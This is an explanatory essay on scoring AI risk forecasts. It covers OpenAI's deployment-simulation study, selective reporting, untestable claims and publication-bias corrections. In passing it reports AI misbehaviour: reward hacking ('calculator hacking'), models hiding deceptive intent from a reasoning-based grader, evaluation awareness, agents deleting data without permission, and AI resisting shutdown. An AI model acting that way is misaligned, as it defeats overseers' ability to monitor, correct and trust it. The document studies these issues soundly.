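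The second hypothesis did better, but its result depends on the version of the forecasts. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and began looking at the outcomes on 21 April. It later found two mistakes that had both favoured the simulation. One had weakened the estimates from challenging prompts, and the other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The table shows the p-values at each stage.

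| Version | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March forecasts | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April forecasts | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After both corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues advise against calling the final 0.047 confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only ones that could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, did not clearly beat either alternative.

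### The 92% figure

The study's best-known result covers the 13 cases in which the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate rose or fell in 12 of these cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, and the team analysed the others, from earlier releases, in retrospect. Three of the baseline's six misses were ties, because the challenging prompts drew no extremist content from any of the models and so predicted neither an increase nor a decrease. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times. For GPT-5.4 alone, each was right in seven of nine cases.

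Selecting the cases where the real rate changed a lot also sorts forecasts by outcome, which Tichy warned against. A reviewer can reasonably care most about large changes, but can select cases by the predicted change instead. Going by the published rates, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases. It got the direction right in ten of them, compared with six for the challenging prompts. The simulation still did better when cases were selected this way, although the number of cases is small.

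The same selection has a stronger effect on the comparison with GPT-5.2's old rates. The simulation's forecast was closer than the old rate for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but the old rate was certain to be off by at least that factor for all 11. The simulation was closer for three of the nine behaviours that changed less.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a log scale, across 60 pairs of behaviour and release. A high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, so any method that rates fabricated facts as common and extremism as rare will score well. For GPT-5.4, the correlation with actual rates, calculated from the table above, is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

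### The search for new misbehaviour

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour, which is consistent with the third hypothesis. The threshold of about 3 per 100,000 comes from the sample size. A behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The team allowed for up to ten new behaviours, so the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%.

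This calculation assumes that the audit finds every behaviour that appears at least ten times. There is little evidence for this. In a retrospective test, the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first emerged, but the test covered only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. If the audit had a 50% chance of detecting a new behaviour, finding nothing would favour the hypothesis by only 2 to 1.

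### What scoring the whole list prevents

OpenAI had registered its list of behaviours in advance, so it could not quietly drop a bad forecast. Omitting one behaviour, fabricated facts, would have changed the main result by making the average score favour the simulation over GPT-5.2's old rates. A company choosing what to report afterwards could easily have justified that omission, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that removing personal details from conversations may cause false alarms in this category.

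Registration also fixed the scoring rule in advance. The team chose a rule that gives more weight to common behaviours, so a 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts worsened the simulation's score more than a 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Someone free to pick a rule afterwards could have counted wins instead and reported 11 out of 20.

The team had committed to measuring GPT-5.4 from the seventh to the 21st day after release. Fixing the dates mattered too, because in the earlier models a typical behaviour's rate varied more from week to week while one model was in use than from one model to the next. If OpenAI had been free to choose the weeks, it would have had considerable control over the outcome.

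People have still quoted the results selectively. OpenAI's public summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes the simulation as substantially better than both alternatives for behaviours that changed a lot. It does not mention the failed first hypothesis, which Williams and colleagues had reported since the first public version of their paper. A forum post, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, attributes the 92% to the GPT-5.4 study, although most of the cases came from earlier models. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported that the simulation had "correctly predicted error trends 92 percent of the time", without mentioning that the figure covers only large changes.

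### What OpenAI still decided

OpenAI chose the 20 behaviours. It did not include help with biological weapons or hacking as separate categories, though many of the most important safety claims are about them. The method is also poorly suited to rare disasters, because OpenAI estimates that it can't measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

The company also chose to exclude conversations with users who don't allow their data to be used for improving models, as well as Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from outside developers and from Codex, its coding agent. The forecasts and the outcomes exclude the same conversations, so the comparison is fair. But someone planning to misuse ChatGPT has good reason to opt out or use a Temporary Chat, so true rates of misuse may be higher than the forecast or measured rates.

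An AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded both the simulated and the real replies. If it misses half of all harassment cases, it will do so in both sets, and the forecast will look accurate even though both measured rates are half the true rates. To detect deceptive behaviours, the grader relies partly on the model's written reasoning, so it may miss deception by a model that conceals its intentions there.

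The team also chose to change the simulation in April. Williams and colleagues say nobody on the team had seen the outcomes, but the model had been in use for weeks and readers can't verify this. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because the conversations are private. They can make rougher forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. In the study, WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own data. In a companion post, OpenAI reports that 95% of WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. Outsiders could score their own forecasts only if OpenAI published the true rates.

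OpenAI chose to run the study and publish it, including an unflattering result. It did not have to do either for its next model.

### What later system cards did

OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and described the method as still experimental. For example, it expected about 56 in 100,000 replies to break its harassment policy. The GPT-5.6 card, published in July, did not score these forecasts. OpenAI explained that it had changed the simulation so much that it was "infeasible to fairly validate them", and promised to make validation a priority in future cards.

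The change was evidently large. The July card forecasts 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of the earlier figure for GPT-5.5, yet it reports no significant difference in harassment between simulations of the two models. Most of the drop must therefore come from how OpenAI measured harassment or which conversations it used. Improving the simulation is a good reason to change it, but after each change OpenAI can't score its previous forecasts unless it keeps the old version running long enough to check them.

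The July card measures how realistic the simulation is by comparing GPT-5.5's real conversations with a replay of them. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This tests the simulated environment, but not the accuracy of forecasts for a new model. The card also reports no calculator hacking in the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is only mildly reassuring because the earlier simulation badly underestimated that behaviour.

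The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol, used as a coding agent inside OpenAI, would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI writes that it saw increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored real internal use. This is only a partial check, because the card doesn't give a forecast and an outcome for each category.

OpenAI's August card for the updated GPT-5.6 models, *GPT-5.6* (2026), returned to testing for forbidden content with challenging prompts. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used simulation only for internal coding work. Over 54,218 tasks, the company's monitor flagged 34 seriously unwanted actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models.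 The card's safety and alignment sections contain no new forecasts for ChatGPT conversations and no scores for the July forecasts.

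## What about risk claims whose outcome cannot be observed?

OpenAI could score its forecasts for GPT-5.4 because it released the model and measured what followed. Many risk claims can't be scored this way. A developer may withhold a model it thinks too dangerous, or a warning may lead to a safeguard that prevents the harm. Other claims concern events that are extremely rare, are decades away or have no agreed test. All of these claims will be missing from a track record even if nobody is hiding anything.

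### Models that nobody releases

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, but nobody could tell from that release what an immediate one would have done.

Bail decisions have the same problem, because a judge can learn whether a defendant would come back to court only by releasing them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, studied how to evaluate predictions when earlier decisions determine which outcomes ("labels") anyone can see.

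Because of this gap, only one of two kinds of error can be observed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes advising a company that wanted software to help approve small loans. Repayment records showed which was right when a loan officer had approved a loan that the software would have refused, but there were no records when the officer had refused a loan that the software would have approved, because the loan was never made. Similarly, releasing a dangerous model may cause a visible incident, but withholding a harmless one produces no evidence of the mistake.

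Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers recovers part of the missing information. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each of two judges.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 600 | 800 |
| Released but did not return | 60 | 140 |
| Failure rate among those released | 10% | 17.5% |

Random assignment makes the two groups of defendants alike on average. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, the 200 extra releases account for the 80 extra failures, a failure rate of 40%. The strict judge was therefore right to see these 200 defendants as riskier, although 120 of them returned to court.

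The strict judge also has the better visible record, simply from avoiding hard cases. Likewise, if a developer withholds every doubtful model, its claims about the models it releases will tend to be correct, whether or not its fears about the others were justified.

Researchers can also use the lenient judge's cases to test a prediction program, with a method that Lakkaraju and colleagues call *contraction*. The program ranks the 800 released defendants by risk, and the researchers count the riskiest 200 as detained. If fewer than 60 of the remaining 600 failed to return, the program did better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

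Neither comparison provides information about the 200 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained. If the court had released all 1,000, the failure rate could have been anything from 14% to 34%. De-Arteaga (2018) explains that standard corrections for selection fail when some cases have no chance of getting a label. D'Amour adds that nobody sees both judges decide the same case. Data from two decision-makers can therefore narrow the possible range for a new system, but can't reduce it to a single figure without an assumption about how far their decisions overlap.

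*Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) sets out strict requirements for comparing judges. The assignment of cases to decision-makers must be as good as random, the decision-makers must differ in leniency, and the choice of decision-maker must affect the outcome only through the decision. In the paper's main example, patent examiners, the last condition would fail if some examiners also gave firms useful advice.

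AI developers meet few of these conditions. Each one judges its own models, and a lenient developer may also have different customers and weaker safeguards. Developers' decisions also affect one another, since an attacker who can't get one company's model may use a rival's. A proper comparison would need a pool of borderline models, several independent panels of differing strictness, random assignment, and developers willing to follow the verdicts. There are probably too few borderline models for a precise answer, and few people would want chance to influence whether a model that might cause a catastrophe is released.

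The method looks more practical for decisions about access. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge may set bail at an amount the defendant can't pay, so bail is not a simple choice between release and detention. Developers can also release an AI model in degrees. Suppose thousands of organisations apply to use a model with fewer filters, and the developer randomly assigns each application to a reviewer. If lenient reviewers' extra approvals led to no extra misuse, the strict reviewers were probably too cautious about those applicants. This would test judgements about users, but not judgements about a model that nobody outside the company may use.

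### Warnings that prevent the harm

Suppose a forecaster warns that an AI-run cyberattack will probably shut down a hospital by the end of 2027. Hospitals respond by isolating their backups, and no shutdown occurs. Under a simple hit rate, the warning counts as a miss, even if it saved lives.

Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, argues in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* that disaster managers should instead count the harm they avoided. By that standard, a disaster that kills 4,000 people when it could have killed 100,000 is a success. The aim is sensible, but only the 4,000 deaths can be observed, so a forecaster who gets credit for the difference has a reason to exaggerate how many people could have died.

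Conditional claims avoid counting a prevented harm as a failed prediction. The forecaster could give a 60% chance of a shutdown if hospitals keep their current defences, and 10% if they all isolate their backups now. If they all do so, a reviewer can score the 10% forecast and mark the 60% one as void. The forecaster isn't penalised for persuading hospitals to act, but gets no credit for the harm avoided either, because no one can observe what would have happened otherwise.

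The wording of the condition matters. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of forecasting COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when deaths are rising, so a forecaster may reasonably predict more deaths with a mandate while believing that the mandate saves lives.

The same confusion can arise with AI safeguards. Suppose a safeguard halves the risk of an incident, from 30% to 15% for each of 100 dangerous models and from 2% to 1% for each of 100 mild ones. If developers protect 90 of the dangerous models and ten of the mild ones, the average incident rate will be 13.6% for protected models and 4.8% for unprotected ones, which makes a useful safeguard look harmful.

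Karger and colleagues therefore ask what would happen if a policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same for the time being. Subtracting this forecast from one made without the policy estimates the policy's effect. But real safeguards arrive late and alongside other changes, so even the forecast for the option actually chosen may assume conditions too different from the real ones to be scored.

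Occasionally an accident shows part of what happens without a safeguard, as when Anthropic's biological filters were missing for its contractors. But vendors had vetted these people, so their behaviour is weak evidence about what the public would have done without the filters.

### Very rare and final events

Predictions of rare events are hard to score even when everyone can see the outcome. It takes 32 years without the event for the evidence to favour a yearly risk of 1% over one of 10% by 20 to 1, and smaller risks are much harder to tell apart. If one expert puts the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.1%, a year without a catastrophe favours the lower estimate by only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009 to 1. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two experts would then give the second a 50.2% chance of being right.

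It would take 332 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour an annual risk of 0.1% over one of 1% by 20 to 1, because (0.999/0.99)ⁿ first exceeds 20 at n = 332. Even if the true annual risk is 0.1%, there is a 28% chance of a catastrophe in that time. A single catastrophe would favour the higher estimate by 10 to 1, which would offset the evidence from about 254 years without one.

Observing many separate systems can provide the evidence sooner. If the risk is that an AI agent deletes a company's records, observing 332 companies with similar agents for one year gives a reviewer as much evidence as observing one company for 332 years, as long as the failures are independent. This method does not work for a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

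In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a forecast below 1%. The events' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculate that showing with 95% confidence that the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score.

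These numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and chance differences between the questions outweigh a tiny difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests that about a thousand questions with true probabilities below 1% would be enough under either rule. Exaggeration of small risks is therefore detectable where similar events are common, such as minor security incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that nothing in the past resembles human extinction by AI closely enough to show that skill at other forecasts carries over, and this objection is harder to answer.

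Extinction forecasts also reverse the forecaster's dilemma. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts, so a forecaster who says 0% gets the best score whatever the true risk.

Even waiting decades may barely test a risk forecast, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows. The Forecasting Research Institute held it in 2022 with 169 participants, including experts in relevant fields and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. If humanity reaches 2100, that outcome will favour the superforecasters' estimate by only 1.03 to 1 (0.9962/0.97).

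### Near-term indicators as a substitute

Some claims could eventually be tested, but too late to help anyone decide whom to trust, and others have no agreed test. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, to which forecasters gave a 96% chance. They agreed with the number, but only because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, a definition they thought too narrow to matter for policy. The tournament instead asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The answer will be clear, but it will depend on one person's opinion.

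Near-term indicators let reviewers score some predictions sooner. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to results that AI later achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
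| MMLU: exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY: questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Someone who looked only at these questions might trust the experts more, including on extinction. But the experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Over the full set of questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

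The institute also compared each person's short-term forecasting accuracy with their views on long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. This gives no support for using the accuracy scores to decide whose extinction estimate to believe. Short-term skill may still matter, since there were only 38 questions, few of them about AI, and the participants' skill varied little.

Indicators measure how well people predict numerical outcomes with early deadlines, which limits the questions they can cover. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or trends that moved slowly. Such questions favor people who expect little change, whereas arguments about AI catastrophe usually concern a sudden break with the past.

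### Reciprocal scoring

Another substitute, *reciprocal scoring*, does not use outcomes. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for predicting another group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to research the question carefully and report honestly, each person's best strategy is to do the same.

But other strategies can also be stable. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they all predict the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, but they would also win if they all said zero. Karger and colleagues show that the lazy answers no longer win if everyone knows that one participant always works hard and they all expect careful research to lead to the same answer.

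Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would later be known. They asked 1,284 members of the public to forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They randomly assigned participants to compete for accuracy (ordinary scoring), to compete at matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), or to enter a prize draw in which accuracy did not matter. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, respectively. Reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring, and both beat the prize draw. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, ordinary scoring did slightly better than reciprocal scoring (p = 0.03).

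The experiment is good evidence that people make an effort when their target is a well-informed panel. It is weaker evidence about extinction forecasts, because the superforecasters in the experiment were competing to predict real outcomes accurately. If nobody will ever see the outcome, nothing outside the groups keeps their shared view close to the truth.

Reciprocal scoring measures how well someone predicts informed opinion, so people who disagree with that opinion for good reason score worse. Suppose an AI company's employee has seen confidential evidence and puts a risk at 10%, but expects the other group's median to be 1%. The employee will score best by answering 1%. Karger and colleagues reply that in a large group somebody else will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss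 it. This reply works for information like an obscure article, but not for confidential evidence that none of the 50 can access.

The choice of panel also affects which answers score well. In 2022, those answers would have been very different for a panel of AI experts than for a panel of superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor add that future participants can now easily copy the published medians from that tournament, so estimates could converge without new evidence.

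### Judging the reasoning

Independent experts can instead grade the argument for a claim by asking what evidence the claimant had, whether the conclusion followed, and whether the claimant considered the main objections. METR did this when it accepted Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research but found the evidence for it inadequate. Experts could review claims about a withheld model in the same way. Hindsight could not sway them, because nobody knows what releasing the model would have caused.

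*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends a related method, in which forecasters predict how their peers will rate the insight of an explanation or the value of a proposed way to reduce a risk. This rewards people for producing and recognising useful arguments, but a persuasive argument can still have a false conclusion.

Expert review measures how sound the judges think the reasoning is, so the choice of judges becomes the new source of selection. A follow-up to the 2022 tournament traced many disagreements about AI risk to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. Judges who expect technology to change society slowly will find different gaps in an argument than judges who expect rapid change. Companies can also influence the result by deciding who sees confidential evidence. Publishing each judge's verdict would at least show how much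 the grade depends on the judge.

### Should untestable claims earn credit?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on extinction probabilities. They argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that an estimate made without a tested method can't justify it. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to work on AI safety or take up forecasting. They don't think a good record of forecasting elections or benchmarks makes someone's extinction estimates reliable, although they accept it as evidence for forecasts of similar milestones.

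One objection to leaving these claims out is that it penalises people who work on the gravest risks. Someone who spends ten years on extinction may have no scored claims, while someone who predicts chip sales builds a long record. Forecasters who want a reputation would then move to subjects with observable outcomes. The same rule credits a developer for releasing a risky model that happens to cause no harm, but not for correctly withholding one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that even modest improvements in forecasting over one to five years could save enough lives to justify the effort.

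It seems right to withhold credit for accuracy when the outcome cannot be observed, because a grade would only record how plausible the claim sounded. But the same rule has to apply to claims that the risk is negligible and to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, since these are just as untested. When a reader of their essay objected that uncertainty applies in both directions, they answered that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. That argument is about how to act under uncertainty and does not make low estimates more accurate.

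A reviewer can also withhold credit for an untestable claim without counting it as a failure. If 30 of the developer's 200 claims were untestable, the reviewer could grade the other 170, leave the 30 out of the hit rate, and list them separately to explain why each couldn't be tested. People who work on extinction risk would still lack a record on their main claim, but many of them hold views that imply something observable sooner. For example, a researcher who expects AI systems to resist shutdown within ten years can say what early signs should appear in tests within two years, and what results would count against the theory.

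## Can statistics correct for claims that were never scored?

The developer in the running example left 104 claims unscored. Unlike untestable claims, these have outcomes, but readers don't know them. Researchers who combine published studies have a similar problem because many studies are never published, and statisticians have been proposing corrections for this since the 1970s.

### Rosenthal's fail-safe N

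A result is conventionally called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Theodore Sterling warned in 1959 that journals might favour such results. In 1995 Sterling and two colleagues found that 95.6% of psychology papers using significance tests reported a significant result.

In *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal (1979) described an extreme case in which journals are full of the 5% of studies that reached significance by chance, while the other 95% sit in researchers' file drawers. He proposed calculating how many hidden studies it would take to overturn a conclusion, a number that became known as the *fail-safe N*. He did not claim that this solved the problem.

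The calculation starts with each study's Z, which is its estimated effect divided by the standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). To combine k studies, add up their Zs and divide by √k. If N hidden studies have an average Z of zero, including them leaves the sum unchanged but raises the divisor to √(k + N). The fail-safe N is the number that brings the combined result down to 1.645, the one-sided threshold for significance:

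N = (ΣZ)² / 1.645² − k

Rosenthal and Donald Rubin had used this method in 1978 on 345 studies of how people's expectations influence others. They got a fail-safe N of 65,122 and thought it unlikely that so many unpublished studies existed. *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* (Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos, 2014) gives Rosenthal's rule of thumb that there is little to worry about if N exceeds 5k + 10, where k is the number of studies in the analysis.

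The equivalent for a track record is the number of unscored misses that would lower the hit rate to a chosen level. The developer has 84 hits among 96 scored claims, so 72 more misses would lower its hit rate to 84/168, or 50%. Rosenthal needed a rule of thumb because nobody knew how many studies were hidden, but a reader with a claim register knows that 104 claims are unscored, so 72 more misses are possible.

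### What is wrong with it

The fail-safe N depends heavily on what the hidden studies are like. Schonemann and Scargle (2008), in *A Generalized Publication Bias Model*, retell a counterexample that Richard Darlington devised in 1980. Suppose researchers run 6,900 studies of effects that don't exist, and journals publish only the 345 that reach significance by chance, leaving 6,555 unpublished. Rosenthal's formula would give a fail-safe N of about 187,000 for the 345 published studies, so a reader would wrongly conclude that hidden studies could not explain the result.

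The formula wrongly assumes that the hidden studies have an average Z of zero. If all the studies together average zero and journals have published the highest results, the hidden ones must average less than zero. *Psychological Bulletin*, which had published Rosenthal's article, rejected Darlington's paper in 1981 and a similar one by another critic in 1988. The objection appeared in a statistics journal that year.

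The track-record version also makes an assumption about the hidden claims, but a pessimistic one, that all of them failed. In that case, it would take 72 more claims to lower the hit rate to 50%. If a quarter of them held, it would take 144, but the developer has only 104 unscored claims. Since that number is known, it is clearer to ask how many of them must have failed. The overall hit rate is 50% or lower only if at least 88 of the 104 failed, and only 48 did.

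Another objection is that the fail-safe N shows whether an effect would stay significant, but not how large it is. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, advised against the method in version 5.2 of its handbook, partly for this reason. A track record has the same problem, because somebody has to choose the level of accuracy that counts as failure. It takes 72 hidden misses to lower the accuracy to 50% but only 24 to lower it to 70%, and a developer would rather quote the 72.

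### Funnel plots and trim and fill

A *funnel plot* shows each study as a point, with its estimated effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis. The most precise studies are at the top. The results of small studies vary more by chance, so the points should spread out evenly towards the bottom, like an upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one of the bottom corners will be empty.

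*Trim and fill* tries to repair the gap:

1. Remove the small studies that make the plot lopsided.
2. Estimate the centre of the funnel from the studies that remain.
3. Put the removed studies back, and add an invented mirror image of each on the other side of the centre.
4. Calculate the average effect again, including the invented studies.

The repaired average is right only if missing studies caused the gap. Cochrane lists other possible causes. Small trials are often less rigorous, which can exaggerate their results, and they may enrol sicker patients who benefit more from the treatment. For example, small trials suggested that magnesium injections saved lives after heart attacks, but a very large trial found no evidence of this. A funnel plot of those trials is lopsided, but it can't show whether unpublished trials or poor methods caused this.

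A symmetrical funnel plot doesn't prove that reporting was complete either. If a treatment has no effect and journals favour significant results in both directions, the missing studies will come from the middle of the funnel and the plot will stay symmetrical.

### Selection models

A *selection model* estimates how the chance of publication depends on a study's result. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) gives the example of a journal that publishes every significant result and 10% of the others. Suppose 1,000 studies test treatments that do nothing. About 50 will be significant by chance. The journal publishes all of those, plus 95 of the other 950, so about a third of the published studies report an effect.

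To correct for selective publication, a statistician first assumes what the results would look like without selection, usually a bell curve around each true effect. The statistician then divides the possible results into ranges, such as significant and not significant, and finds the publication rates and true effects that best explain the published studies. Larry Hedges proposed a model of this kind in 1992. Much of the information comes from results near the significance threshold. Without selection, results just above and just below it should be about equally common, so if ten times as many published results are just above it, journals were probably about ten times as likely to publish those.

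Andrews and Kasy show that repeat experiments can reveal how much publication favors statistically significant results. Suppose a second team repeats each published study in the same way and reports the result whatever it is. Without selection, pairs with a significant original and a non-significant repeat should be as common as the reverse. If there are 60 pairs of the first kind and two of the second, significant results were about 30 times as likely to be published. Using replications in experimental economics and psychology, Andrews and Kasy estimated a ratio of more than 30. They had no replications for research on minimum wages, so they compared studies of different precision. They found that journals were about three times as likely to publish a significant loss of jobs as a non-significant result.

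The share of findings that replicate is much less informative. *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* (2022) compares three very different publication policies, one of which is to publish everything. In its example, 77% of significant findings replicate under each policy, because the rate leaves out original findings that were not significant. Similarly, someone could regrade the developer's 96 scored claims, confirm every grade and learn nothing about the 104 that were never scored.

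### Why these methods rarely suit risk claims

Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* that the standard way to combine studies requires an estimate and a standard error from each one. In the simplest version, all the studies estimate the same effect, but a forecast about chip exports and a conclusion about biological weapons have no effect in common. A yes/no claim also turns out either true or false and has no standard error, so it cannot be placed on a funnel plot.

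Selection models can detect missing studies because they are built on an assumption about what a complete set of results would look like, but there is no such expectation for a hit rate. A record of 84 hits and 12 misses could come from a developer that scored all 96 of its claims and was right 87.5% of the time, or from one that made more claims and left some of the failed ones unscored.

Statistical corrections could work for safety tests that measure the same quantity repeatedly, such as trials of how much a model helps novices with laboratory work. But Cochrane recommends having at least ten studies before testing whether a funnel plot is lopsided, and Reuel, Chim and colleagues found that AI benchmark results usually come from a single party.

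### Weighting the scored claims

*Inverse-probability weighting* needs no common effect or standard errors. Each scored claim counts as several claims, according to how likely it was to be scored. The developer scored 60% of its hits, so each scored hit stands for 1/0.6 hits. It scored 20% of its misses, so each scored miss stands for five:

84/0.6 + 12/0.2 = 140 + 60 = 200

Of these 200 claims, 140 held, which gives the true hit rate of 70%.

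The catch is that nobody can work out the 60% and 20% from the scored claims. The 60% is 84 divided by all 140 hits, including the 56 that nobody scored. A reader who knows only that there were 84 scored hits, 12 scored misses and 200 claims in total could choose any of these pairs of rates:

| Share of hits scored | Share of misses scored | Estimated hits | Estimated misses | Estimated hit rate |
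|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44.7% | 100% | 188 | 12 | 94% |
| 48% | 48% | 175 | 25 | 87.5% |
| 60% | 20% | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| 84% | 12% | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 100% | 10.3% | 84 | 116 | 42% |

Every row fits the data perfectly, and the first and last rows are the worst-case bounds. The total rules out some pairs of rates, such as 60% and 40%, which would imply only 170 claims, but a single total can't determine two unknown rates. The developer may know its own rates, but only if it also knows how the unscored claims turned out, in which case it could publish those outcomes.

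Weighting can correct for unscored claims without knowing their outcomes if the choice of which claims to score depended only on something visible. In the earlier example of routine and novel claims, we could get the scoring rates of 80% and 20% from the register. Dividing each group's scored hits by its scoring rate gives the correct total of 72/0.8 + 10/0.2 = 140 hits.

### The Begg–Greenes correction

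Doctors have a similar problem when they evaluate a screening test, because they usually reserve the definitive test for patients whose screening result suggests disease. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates this with 500 hypothetical patients who have a scan for cancer. Some of them then have a biopsy to determine whether they have it.

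| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Patients who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers found | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated cancers among all patients | 67 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The *Begg–Greenes correction* takes the cancer rate among biopsied patients in each column and applies it to everyone in that column. Two-thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, which suggests about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans. One in eight biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, which suggests 50 cancers among the 400 patients with normal scans. By this estimate, the scan detected about 67 of 117 cancers, so its estimated sensitivity falls to 57%. Its estimated specificity, the share of healthy patients with a normal scan, rises from 58% to 91%.

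This assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy were no more likely to have cancer than those who didn't. If doctors chose the 40 patients with normal scans because they had worrying symptoms, the true number of cancers among all patients with normal scans is probably below 50. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) repeats the advice to give the definitive test to a random selection of patients who screened negative. Without this, data on these patients can be scarce. In the paper's own prostate cancer study, only one of the 221 men who were negative on all three screening tests had a biopsy, and that was because a computer system had spotted something suspicious.

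AI developers collect similar data when an automated monitor flags some transcripts and staff read mostly those. Misbehaviour in unread transcripts never counts against the monitor, so the monitor seems more sensitive than it is. Begg and Greenes' method could correct this if staff also read some unflagged transcripts and chose them without using other clues about which were bad.

The method does not help with the developer's 200 claims, which have no visible label to group them by. Treating them all as one group applies the scored hit rate of 84/96 to all 200, which gives 87.5% again.

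### How the corrections did in simulations

Researchers know the true answer in a simulation, so they can check whether a correction recovers it. Corbin and colleagues also tried weighting in simulations, and it recovered the true performance under all five of their ways of selecting cases.

Weighting also worked in the two scenarios where selection depended on the outcome. When the simulation kept every case where the event happened but only half of the others, 86% of the model's positive predictions appeared to be correct. Weighting brought this back to the true 75%. The correction worked because Corbin and colleagues had set the selection rates themselves and used those same rates for the weights. They acknowledge that in practice analysts have to estimate the rates.

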